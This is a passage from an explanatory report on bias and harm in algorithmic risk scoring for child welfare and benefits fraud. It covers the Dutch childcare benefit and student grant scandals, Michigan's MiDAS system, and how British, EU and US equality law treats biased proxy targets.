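The racial results are much less certain. Without the score, staff investigated Black children with below-median risk 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when staff had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The gap in hospital harm also appeared to shrink, but that change was not statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for harm across several disadvantaged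 groups, but the researchers traced that result to a software error.

### Human review as a safeguard

Evidence on how staff use scores is less encouraging in Douglas, another Colorado county. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of discussions of 207 reports, recorded soon after the county had introduced a similar tool. Teams saw scores for only some of the reports. They welcomed scores that matched their own view and ignored those in the middle of the range. When a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying it gave too much weight to a family's past. The researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed.

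Timing may explain the difference from the trial, though nobody has tested this. The Douglas teams were supposed to look at the score after reaching an initial view, whereas the teams in the trial looked before their main discussion. Allegheny's screeners also form a view first, but under the high-risk default someone must actively decide to depart from the score.

Human review works as a safeguard only if staff can recognise a wrong score and are willing to reject it. In Allegheny County, a technical fault showed screeners some incorrect scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow these than correct ones. This was a limited test, because most of the incorrect scores were close to the correct ones and following them would usually have done little harm.

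Cheng and colleagues also interviewed staff, who said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for things the tool got wrong. The model predicted its targets better than staff did, but staff were trying to judge other things, such as whether the child was safe now. Some of those judgements will count as mistakes if accuracy is measured by removals.

Staff are also inconsistent, though. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to investigate cases with the same score. Families can do little to correct errors in either the score or the staff's judgement. The Associated Press reported that parents in Allegheny County and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the score.

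### When bias in selection lowers a group's score

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that under certain conditions, a model trained on past investigations will predict lower risk for a group the more biased staff were against that group when choosing whom to investigate. This is the opposite of what the common slogan "bias in, bias out" suggests.

Their model describes police searches, but it also fits child protection. As before, X stands for the recorded facts and Y* for the true outcome, which is now whether a child is in danger. U is what staff notice but don't record, such as the caller's tone. Staff investigate group A when the probability of danger given X and U, P(Y* = 1 | X, U), is at least c. They investigate group B on weaker evidence, with a threshold of c − τ, where τ measures their bias.

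Suppose groups A and B each have 100 families with identical records. In each group, 20 calls sound alarming, and half of the children in those cases are in danger. The other 80 calls sound vague, and 5 per cent of those children are in danger, so the true rate is 14 per cent in both groups. Staff investigate only the alarming calls about group A, but every call about group B. A model can learn three different things from the results.

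| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, using investigated families only | 10/20 = 50% | 14/100 = 14% |
| Whether staff investigated | 20/100 = 20% | 100/100 = 100% |
| Danger found, counting uninvestigated families as safe | 10/100 = 10% | 14/100 = 14% |

In the first row, the bias reverses. Group B gets the lower score because its results include vague calls as well as alarming ones, while group A's come only from alarming ones. In the other two rows, the scores reproduce the staff's bias. Rambachan and Roth found the same patterns when they simulated different degrees of police bias using data on searches in New York.

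The invented Rotterdam example had the opposite result because the extra investigations of women followed tips, which were stronger evidence than the themed checks. Investigating a group more often can therefore raise or lower its score, depending on how strong the evidence behind the extra investigations is.

The reversal depends on several assumptions. Staff must know something relevant that the data lack, and must apply a lower threshold to one group rather than, for example, misjudging its members more erratically. The analyst must train the model only on investigated cases, without correcting for how staff chose them. The outcome must be free of bias. The proof also assumes that the model can use group membership. If the model can't, the result still holds when other inputs fully reveal the group, but otherwise the effect can go either way. The theorem compares only more biased staff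 with less biased staff, so it doesn't guarantee that the resulting score is fair.

Allegheny meets some of these conditions. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, before the tool, staff were roughly 9 to 10 points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child with the same potential for future maltreatment. That alone could have lowered Black children's scores. But the assumption that the outcome is unbiased is doubtful, because investigators and courts may also remove Black children on weaker evidence. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which reports about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to lead to foster care than reports about White children with the same potential for maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 per cent of that difference. If Allegheny is similar, most of the bias came from the removal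 decisions that the model learned to predict, and the slogan may be right about this tool.

### What a fair comparison with unaided staff requires

A county deciding whether to introduce a score needs to compare staff who have it with staff who don't, whereas one deciding whether to automate decisions needs to know how the score would perform alone. Grimon and Mills could only estimate how it would perform alone, because a trial was legally and practically impossible. They estimated that staff who had the score did better than the score would have done alone.

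Both sides of the comparison should handle similar reports. They should also carry out about the same number of investigations, because the side that investigates more families will tend to miss fewer children in danger, even if its judgement is poor. Random assignment makes the reports similar, and assigning whole households keeps a family from switching sides when someone reports it again. Both sides should also have the same mix of experienced and new staff. The test should use the score as staff see it, including the household rule and any defaults. The ACLU notes that the developers mostly reported accuracy for individual children, although staff see one result per household.

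The outcome should come from outside the child-protection system and cover families whom nobody investigated. Hospital records do both, but they are imperfect because many injuries are accidents. An investigation can also lead to a medical visit, so Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days after each report.

Finally, the trial needs enough children from each group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the investigation rate for Black children from 45 to 35 per cent, it would need about 750 Black children, or more if many were siblings. Allegheny's screeners have discretion over roughly 4,000 reports about Black children a year, so the county could reach that number within months if it withheld the score for randomly chosen households. Detecting a difference in injuries would take much longer.

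## Dutch childcare benefits and student grants: harm and redress

Researchers in the earlier cases mostly counted wrong flags and could seldom find out what happened to the people flagged. A Dutch scandal over childcare benefits showed how much damage a wrong accusation can do. It has become a standard example of a biased algorithm, although strict rules and officials' decisions caused much of the harm. A second Dutch scandal, over student grants, involved no machine learning.

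### What happened to the families

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a childcare benefit. Toeslagen, the benefits branch of the tax authority, pays it in advance and often checks claims only later. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a system based largely on trust and therefore open to abuse. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Toeslagen had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, partly for political reasons, and the Bulgarian case increased that focus.

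Toeslagen accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article on fraud detection in welfare. Parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out why Toeslagen suspected them or which documents were missing. Gilman attributes the vast majority of the accusations to administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting.

The demands were so large mainly because of how Toeslagen and the courts interpreted the law. Until October 2019, parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill could lose the whole year's benefit. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €10,000 and a parent €2,000, but the parent can document paying only €1,500. Toeslagen would reclaim the full €10,000 under an all-or-nothing rule, but only about €420 under a proportionate rule that covered five-sixths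 of the documented €11,500.

Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and many parents spent years in serious financial trouble, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority's decision to fine the finance minister. European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Social Welfare* (2025), which summarises research by Amnesty International, also lists unemployment, evictions and divorces among the harms. Gilman also reports suicides and says that more than 1,600 children were taken into foster care. That figure doesn't show how many of the children would have entered care anyway. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

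### What the risk model did

Toeslagen began using a machine-learning risk model in 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored new applications between 0 and 1 using several dozen inputs, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. Each month, staff reviewed the 100 applications with the highest scores, without seeing which inputs had raised the scores. A review could delay payment and lead to a request for documents. The director of Toeslagen said the aim was to spare parents large repayments by catching errors early.

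One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, but not enough to produce a high score without other risk signs. The minister told the authority that the model included this input because of the results of earlier checks. If those checks had concentrated on foreign nationals for other reasons, their results could have been misleading, as tips could be in the invented Rotterdam example.

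Records exist of the model using the nationality input from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had done so since 2013. Toeslagen dropped the input after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, so it did not have to decide whether using the input was fair. The tax authority explained that better public information and an improved application form had reduced mistakes.

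The model can account for only part of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent staff about 8,400 from 2013 to 2019. Even if every review had ended in an accusation, that is well below the 30,000 parents in Gilman's estimate. The comparison is rough, because Toeslagen also said that staff in principle reviewed every application scoring above 0.8, and a parent could submit more than one. The tax authority also said it did not use the model to choose cases for its group-fraud investigations, although investigators sometimes looked up the scores of people already under suspicion.

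Popular accounts often give the model a larger role. Gilman writes that programmers identified low-income people and ethnic minorities as more likely to commit fraud, and cites press reports that link dual nationality to the scoring. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality only as Dutch. The European AI & Society Fund's summary goes directly from describing the model to reporting tens of thousands of false accusations, though it also mentions the harsh recovery rules. A high score could start a review, but a missing receipt could lead to a debt of €10,000 because of the all-or-nothing rule.

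### Searches by nationality

Officials also used nationality in fraud investigations that didn't depend on the model. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents lost their benefit. Almost all of those who did were of foreign origin.

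Much of this work involved a team that the tax authority set up in 2013 to find people, such as owners of childcare businesses, who organised fraud for others. When the team received a tip, staff requested data on the families involved, including their nationalities, because they reasoned that a group with a shared background might be acting together. The authority found no evidence that this information had ever helped an investigation.

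In two cases from 2014, Toeslagen searched for all claimants of one nationality. In the first, the tax authority had found false deductions for donations in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from a single internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. Staff suspected that someone was exploiting these people. Toeslagen retrieved the records of all Ghanaian nationals who had recently claimed benefits, including 6,047 who had claimed for childcare. Toeslagen's analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. In the second case, two identity numbers from an old fraud investigation became active again, and Toeslagen retrieved the records of 363 Bulgarian claimants. It judged 246 of them risky and decided to send them letters.

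From July 2013, a staff member also requested monthly counts of applications by nationality, to look for sudden increases. Staff later deleted the results, so the authority couldn't establish how long the counts continued.

### The authority's findings and fines

The authority concluded that both the model's nationality input and the fraud searches discriminated by nationality without an objective justification. It objected to the input because foreign nationals can be fully entitled to the benefit. A French parent registered with a Dutch municipality and an Indian parent with a valid residence permit both qualify if they meet the other conditions. An input that combined nationality with registration and residence status would have been more relevant to entitlement and treated fewer people differently because of their passport. The authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination.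 It based its finding about the model on the input, not on error rates, so the finding doesn't show how many more foreign parents the model wrongly selected.

In November 2021, the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Of this, €750,000 was for keeping records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities, €1 million for the model's input and €1 million for the fraud searches. The authority also took into account that the tax authority had misled it in 2017 by denying that it held data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities or used nationality to select people for checks. The tax authority corrected these statements only in April 2019.

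In April 2022, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) imposed a further fine of €3.7 million for a fraud blacklist that the tax authority had kept from 2013 to 2020. The list had no legal basis and contained incorrect and outdated information, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. The minister owed both fines to the Dutch state, so none of the money went to parents.

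The scandal also affected legitimate enforcement. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes in later advice that the tax authority almost stopped using tips about possible violations after it closed the blacklist. The tax authority was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

### A hand-written profile for student grants

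From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. To help choose whom to investigate, it used a risk profile that gave each student between 0 and 180 points. The profile used rules rather than training on past cases, and it gave more points to students who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. DUO counted anyone with at least 60 points as high-risk.

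Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, analysed data on 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019 to see whether an auditor could find the disadvantaged students without data on ethnicity. Their method starts with all students in one group and splits it in two by education, age and distance from parents. It then keeps splitting whichever group varies most in who counts as high-risk, until further splits would make the groups too small. The researchers held back a fifth of the data to test whether the differences between groups could be due to chance.

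For 2014, the method divided the 214,599 students with a usable score into three groups. The researchers then estimated how many students in each group had a non-European migration background, meaning they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe. For these estimates, they used the share that Statistics Netherlands had supplied for each combination of education, age and distance.

| Students in the group | Number | High-risk | Estimated non-European background |
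|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The method split students by the same three traits DUO had used to score them, so the large differences in scores between groups are unsurprising. The figures on migration background are more informative because they came from outside the profile.

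The table also allows a rough estimate of the overall disparity. Let n be the number of students in a group, m the share with a non-European background and h the share at high risk. If background made no further difference within each group, the high-risk share among students with a non-European background would be

Σ(n × m × h) / Σ(n × m) = 11,332 / 40,947, or about 28 per cent.

The same calculation with 1 − m in place of m gives about 18 per cent for other students. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the researchers had no data on the background of individual students. The three rules didn't all work in the same direction. Students over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background, but the profile gave more points to younger students.

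Holstege and colleagues compared how often students received a high-risk score, not how often the score was wrong. DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the students, so nobody knew whether the rest were living where they said. The audit therefore can't show whether students with a non-European background broke the rules more or less often than others.

In 2024, the education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. The profile had scored more than 350,000 students, and the problem had gone unnoticed for over ten years.

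People wrote the profile by hand, without a target variable or labels, so the disparity came from their choice of criteria rather than from biased training data. Using distance makes some sense, since a student registered one street away from their parents could easily still be living at home, but it is harder to see why vocational students would be less honest than university students. Holstege and colleagues say the profile lacked justification. An agency that checks only its machine-learning models for bias would miss a case like this. The chair of the data protection authority has warned that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in Dutch government agencies.

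One advantage of hand-written rules is that anyone who can see them can understand them. Before using its three criteria, DUO could have compared them with national statistics, without access to individual students' backgrounds.

### Why a wrong flag costs poor claimants more

A short delay can do lasting harm to a household without savings. Suppose a nursery charges €1,000 a month and the benefit covers €800. If a review holds up payment for two months, the parents must find an extra €1,600. A couple with savings can cover this, but a single parent without any may have to borrow, miss the rent or give up the nursery place, and possibly lose a job as a result. The data protection authority observed that parents generally can't afford childcare without the benefit, so they couldn't avoid the tax authority's use of their data by not claiming it.

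A wrongful debt harms people more than a delay does. Gilman's main US example is MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state used it to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud without any human review. The state demanded up to four times the original benefit plus interest, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. When it later reviewed over 22,000 of the accusations, it found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud.

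One cause was that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over every week. Someone who earned $650 a week for eight weeks and then lost their job had earned $5,200 in a 13-week quarter, or $400 a week on average. If they truthfully reported no income for the last five weeks, the system recorded a $400 discrepancy for each of those weeks.

Few of the people MiDAS accused could defend themselves in time. It posted questions to their online accounts and allowed ten days for a reply, but many had stopped claiming and no longer checked their accounts, and the system treated a failure to reply as fraud. People then had 30 days to appeal, although the agency often sent its letters to the wrong address or didn't send them at all, and it left more than 90 per cent of calls to its helpline unanswered. Claimants who can't afford a lawyer generally have no right to be given one in such proceedings.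 Gilman argues that individual hearings are a poor remedy for a faulty system, because each person has to fight the same error separately and any repayment comes years later.

The risk of a ruinous debt can also discourage people from claiming benefits. If a missing receipt could cost €10,000, a parent with no savings might reasonably give up a benefit they are entitled to, and an agency that looks only at its spending would count that as a saving.

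Gilman accepts that governments need to prevent fraud. Thieves took an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 per cent of the total paid. But Gilman attributes today's fraud largely to organised criminals, many of whom use stolen identities, and questioning ordinary claimants about their paperwork does little to stop them. In the Bulgarian affair, too, a criminal group committed the fraud, and ordinary parents then faced tougher enforcement. Gilman recommends that agencies start by assuming claimants need support, simplify their forms, test systems before using them and keep people involved in decisions.

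### Compensation so far

The Dutch government has promised victims of the childcare benefits scandal up to €30,000 each, but the payments have been delayed, Gilman reported in spring 2026. Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros, so this may not cover even the original demand. The government announced a €61 million compensation plan for the student-grant checks in 2024. Michigan had refunded $20.8 million by 2017, but a class action against its unemployment agency took until 2024 to win a $20 million settlement for people the state had wrongly accused.

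## How equality law treats a biased proxy target

The class action against Michigan's unemployment agency relied on the right to a fair procedure, so the claimants didn't have to show that MiDAS treated any group worse. Someone who complains that a score is biased against a group has to rely on equality law. Britain, the European Union and the United States have all had rules against neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group, but they are far easier for claimants to use in Europe than in America.

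### One score under three legal systems

Suppose a city office pays housing support to 8,000 people from the ethnic majority and 2,000 from a minority. It trains a scoring model on caseworkers' past decisions to mark a file "violation" or "no violation", and leaves ethnicity out of the inputs. It then investigates the 1,000 people with the highest scores. This group includes 640 of the majority recipients (8 per cent) and 360 of the minority recipients (18 per cent).

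Caseworkers mark half of the investigated files in each group as violations, so the office says the score is equally accurate for both. A panel later reviews those files with names and origins removed. It upholds 90 per cent of the violations recorded against the majority but only 60 per cent of those against the minority.

A minority claimant whom the office investigated and cleared now complains of indirect discrimination. The US column describes the rules as they stood before 2025.

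| | Great Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Equality Act 2010 | Race Equality Directive, through national law | Regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act |
| Comparison group | Other claimants whom the office scores | Other claimants whom the office scores | Other claimants whom the office scores |
| Disadvantage | Affects both the group and the claimant | Affects the group | Affects the group disproportionately |
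| Aim | Legitimate | Legitimate | Substantial and legitimate |
| Proportionality | The score must be a proportionate means | The score must be appropriate and necessary | No equally effective alternative does less harm |
| Burden of proof | Moves to the office once facts suggest discrimination | Same as in Britain | The federal agency that provides the money investigates |
| Remedy | Court declaration, order or damages | Set by national law, but must be effective | Negotiated changes or loss of federal money |

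### Britain: direct and indirect discrimination

Under the Equality Act, a public body generally can't justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age. Leaving ethnicity out of the score makes a claim of direct discrimination harder, but an input that matches a protected characteristic exactly can still support one. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people over state pension age swim free when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords ruled this direct sex discrimination. Language skill is much less closely tied to ethnicity, so a court would probably treat its use as indirect discrimination.

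The minority claimant might have another way to bring a direct discrimination claim. If the caseworkers marked minority files more harshly because of race, the office arguably repeats their discrimination by copying their decisions. British courts have not yet settled that argument.

In the indirect discrimination case *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court looked at everyone to whom the employer had applied the rule. For an indirect claim here, that means comparing 18 per cent with 8 per cent. The office might want to compare the claimant only with majority claimants who have the same recorded features, but that comparison would show no disadvantage, because people with identical features get identical scores.

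*Essop* also helps claimants who can't inspect a model. Ethnic minority and older civil servants passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The court ruled that they had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves, but they didn't have to explain the difference in pass rates.

The office would then have to justify the score. Preventing incorrect payments is a legitimate aim, so the argument would mostly be about proportionality, meaning whether the score helps achieve that aim, whether a less harmful method would also achieve it, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Suppose the office could retrain the score on randomly chosen files that staff had judged without seeing names or origins. The new version would select 9 per cent of the majority and 14 per cent of the minority, and find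 410 violations that the panel would uphold, compared with 396 for the existing score. The office would struggle to defend the existing score unless the retraining were very expensive.

If the claimant wins, a county court can award damages, including for injured feelings. If the discrimination was indirect and unintended, the court must consider other remedies before awarding damages.

The Act defines race to include nationality. The Department for Work and Pensions found that its model referred non-UK nationals more often, so the finding concerns a protected characteristic even though the Department's data on ethnicity has gaps.

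### Bridges and the duty to find out

The public sector equality duty also requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. A claimant can enforce this duty without proving that anyone suffered discrimination.

*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) shows how the duty applies to software. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged a police trial of live facial recognition, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The lower court had seen no clear evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal ruled that the police had still breached the duty, because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased.

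The police said in their defence that the manufacturer wouldn't reveal its training data, for commercial reasons, and that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges understood the manufacturer's position but said that it didn't release the police from their own duty. The officer's check didn't either, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The court also ruled that the police had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that their data protection assessment was flawed. However, it accepted that the two deployments Bridges had complained about were proportionate.

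An office that had never tested its housing score for bias would probably breach the duty too. The outcome is less clear if the office had tested the score only against its own caseworkers' decisions. Such a test can't reveal bias in those decisions, so a claimant could reasonably argue that the office hadn't tested for the relevant bias. *Bridges* didn't settle that question, because a mistaken face match is easier to recognise than a mistaken finding of "violation". Winning on the duty also has limited value, because the office could then carry out a proper assessment, consider the results and keep the score.

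### The European Union's directives and limits on automated decisions

EU equality directives require member states to pass equality laws, and people normally sue under those laws. The directives leave gaps for public benefits. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers social security, health care, education and housing, but it excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. A 1978 directive requires equal treatment of women and men in some parts of social security but excludes most family benefits. The directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation applies to work, not to state benefits. An older benefit claimant who faces extra checks therefore depends mainly on national law.

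Data protection law offers another way to challenge a score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A score can itself count as such a decision if it plays a decisive part in what a person later decides, a point the Austrian courts had to consider. An agency may still make such decisions if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Article 22 applies whether or not the score is biased, so a court could strike down a fair score, or leave an unfair one in place because caseworkers had a real say in the decision.

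### What the AI Act requires of benefit systems

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. An agency might argue that a score used only to select people for a check does none of these things. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but none that profile people.

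Its data rules require developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. The housing office would have to write down that it treats a caseworker's "violation" as a real violation, and defend that assumption. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and try to correct them. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, and people affected by its decisions have a right to an explanation.

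The Act gives little guidance on how to do any of this. Ceccon and colleagues observe that developers must show sufficient efforts to detect and reduce bias, but that the law doesn't define "sufficient". A developer could check whether each ethnic group has enough cases in the training data without checking whether the labels are right, which can matter far more.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems. Under that timetable, they don't yet bind the housing office. Public authorities that already use such systems have until August 2030 to make them comply. The Act also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Dutch student-grant profile, whose indirect discrimination led the government to apologise.

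### The challenge to the French family-benefits score

A case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, raises many of these issues. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), the national family-benefits fund, uses a score to help detect overpayments and errors. It calculates more than 13 million scores a month from data on more than 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

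La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and 14 other organisations filed the case on 15 October 2024. They had asked the fund's director to abolish the score and received no answer, which French law treats as a refusal. Ten more organisations had joined the case by January 2026. According to Amnesty International's *France* (2024), the score harms disabled people and single parents, among others.

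The claimants first argue that the score is an automated decision under Article 22. CNAF replies that a person decides whether to open a check, and that inspectors don't see the scores. But La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants' brief of 30 January, points out that inspectors receive the files in order of score. Minutes of CNAF's ethics committee record that inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1 per cent. The claimants add that if the score had no significant effect on who gets checked, CNAF couldn't show that it needed to process so much personal data. Austria's employment service won its case by showing that advisers could depart from the score, and CNAF may find that harder to show for the files with the highest scores.

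To argue indirect discrimination, the claimants rely on a study of all 2024 recipients by CNAF's statistics department. In the study, single mothers, households with children, unemployed people and people from outside the EU each make up a larger share of the top 5 per cent of scores than of all recipients. CNAF disputes that the study is reliable. It also says its method, by design, targets low-income households more than better-off ones, though it targets those with no income less. It adds that checking people at random, or checking the largest payments, would only shift the burden to other groups.

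A weakness of the study is that CNAF doesn't check everyone in the top 5 per cent of scores. In 2021 it carried out 254,158 checks based on the score, or about 1.9 per cent of households. The claimants consider it extremely unlikely that the differences would disappear among the households checked. They are probably right, but a group could be concentrated between the top 2 and the top 5 per cent and rarely face a check. CNAF could settle this by publishing the make-up of the households it checks.

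The claim of direct discrimination depends on the model's weights. CNAF published the weights for a new version in January 2026. Each weight is an odds ratio, the number by which a trait multiplies the odds of the outcome. The new version uses one formula for months when CNAF had a monthly income-reporting system and another for months when it didn't.

| Trait | Without monthly income system | With monthly income system |
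|---|---|---|
| Partner not working | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If a household's estimated risk is 10 per cent, its odds are 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2.1 would raise the risk to about 19 per cent, and one of 0.4 would lower it to about 4 per cent.

French law protects family situation and economic vulnerability as well as sex and origin. The claimants argue that using any input that reflects one of these traits and raises the score is direct discrimination. CNAF replies that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. This defence is weak. CNAF may need to know that a family has a grown-up child in order to pay the right amount, but that does not mean it needs to treat the child as a sign of error.

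CNAF would have a better argument if it could show that these families are not in a comparable situation. A household on several income-tested benefits has more chances to be overpaid than one with a single fixed payment. The claimants' figures don't compare households with equally complicated claims or show whether the score overstates anyone's risk. But they show that some groups face more checks, and that may be enough to require CNAF to justify the score.

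The French case could go further than a similar one in most countries. As Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, most discrimination laws cover only listed characteristics, so a system can treat people unfairly without breaking the law. Poverty is not a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act. An earlier brief published by ANAS, an association of social workers, also argues that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination. A British court would probably call it indirect discrimination, because some single parents are men.

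La Quadrature du Net reports that France's equality ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, told the court in October 2025 that the score discriminates. The claimants want the court to refer questions to the European Court of Justice and to order CNAF to withdraw the score. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there seems to be no published ruling yet.

### The United States and the retreat from disparate impact

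Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The statute covers only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies wrote regulations that also forbade methods with discriminatory effects, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court ruled that private people can't sue to enforce those regulations. The minority claimant would have to complain to the agency that funds the housing office and hope the agency took up the case.

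Before 2025, the agency would have asked whether the score had a disproportionate effect, whether the office had a substantial legitimate reason for it, and whether an equally effective alternative would do less harm. The complaint looks strong on the invented figures, because the office would find more violations with a retrained score and the gap would narrow.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That December, the Justice Department deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations. Supporters of the change argue that liability for unequal results pushes organisations to take race into account to equalise their results. Without that liability, though, an agency whose scoring system reproduces old prejudices is fairly safe unless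 someone can prove that it meant to discriminate.

Some state laws still let people sue over discriminatory effects. Illinois, for example, allows suits against state and local government over methods that have a discriminatory effect by race or sex. Title VI doesn't cover the federal government's own activities, so it couldn't have helped the Black taxpayers whom the IRS audited more often. They would have to bring a constitutional claim and prove a discriminatory purpose.

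Health care has a more specific rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes, and a 2024 regulation applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, hospitals and other providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

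The duty to identify tools focuses on inputs, but the problem with the care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was its target. The score didn't use race, so a hospital that only checked for tools with race as an input would have missed it, even though the general ban could still apply.

### Whether accuracy can justify the disadvantage

Courts in all three legal systems have refused to let accurate generalisations excuse direct discrimination. British immigration officers at Prague airport questioned Roma travellers more closely than others because Roma were more likely to claim asylum. The House of Lords ruled in 2004 that this was unlawful even though the generalisation was true. In 2011, the European Court of Justice ended an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different prices on the basis of accurate statistics. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the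 US Supreme Court ruled that an employer couldn't make women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average.

Accuracy matters more in an indirect discrimination claim, because an agency must show that its method helps achieve its aim. But accurate predictions of the target support the method only to the extent that the target measures that aim. The housing office's caseworkers confirmed half of its selections in each group, but according to the panel, 45 per cent of the majority selections and 30 per cent of the minority selections were right. The office's evidence shows that the score predicts what caseworkers will write, but the office's legal aim is to find incorrect payments.

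The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill had defended its hiring tests with a study showing that people with higher scores got better ratings from their supervisors. The court found the study inadequate, partly because there was no way to know what criteria the supervisors had used to compare workers, so the ratings could have reflected bias as well as ability. That was an employment case, but a benefits agency that validates its score against staff opinions relies on the same kind of evidence.

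An agency could reply, with some force, that every target is imperfect and that nobody can observe real fraud. A court shouldn't demand a perfect label, but it could reasonably ask for a blind review of a few hundred files. If the agency had done one and found similar error rates in both groups, its accuracy figures would be much stronger evidence. British courts let public bodies take limited budgets into account, but saving money can't justify discrimination by itself.

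The defence is strongest when the label accurately records something the agency legitimately cares about. Austria's employment service could show that its score predicted actual days in work. A claimant would then have to challenge how the service used the forecast, for example by arguing that it withheld training from people who would have benefited.

### Proving bias when the data are missing or secret

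People seldom know that they were selected because of a score. In Britain's advances system, even the caseworkers don't know, which hides the fact a discrimination claim would depend on. Such a claim normally has to reach a British county court within six months.

Claimants who do find out can sometimes build a case from indirect evidence. They can estimate ethnicity from names and neighbourhoods, as Elzayn and colleagues did for US taxpayers, or from national statistics on who has the traits that raise a score. Neither method shows a particular person's ethnicity, but a group comparison doesn't require that. The estimate needs to be good enough that a court would infer discrimination if the agency couldn't explain the difference.

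European courts can count secrecy against the agency. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish dispute over an opaque pay system, the European Court of Justice ruled that once women showed that they earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it ruled that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a court could take into account an employer's refusal to reveal anything. A claimant against the housing office could make the same argument if it refused to publish selection rates.

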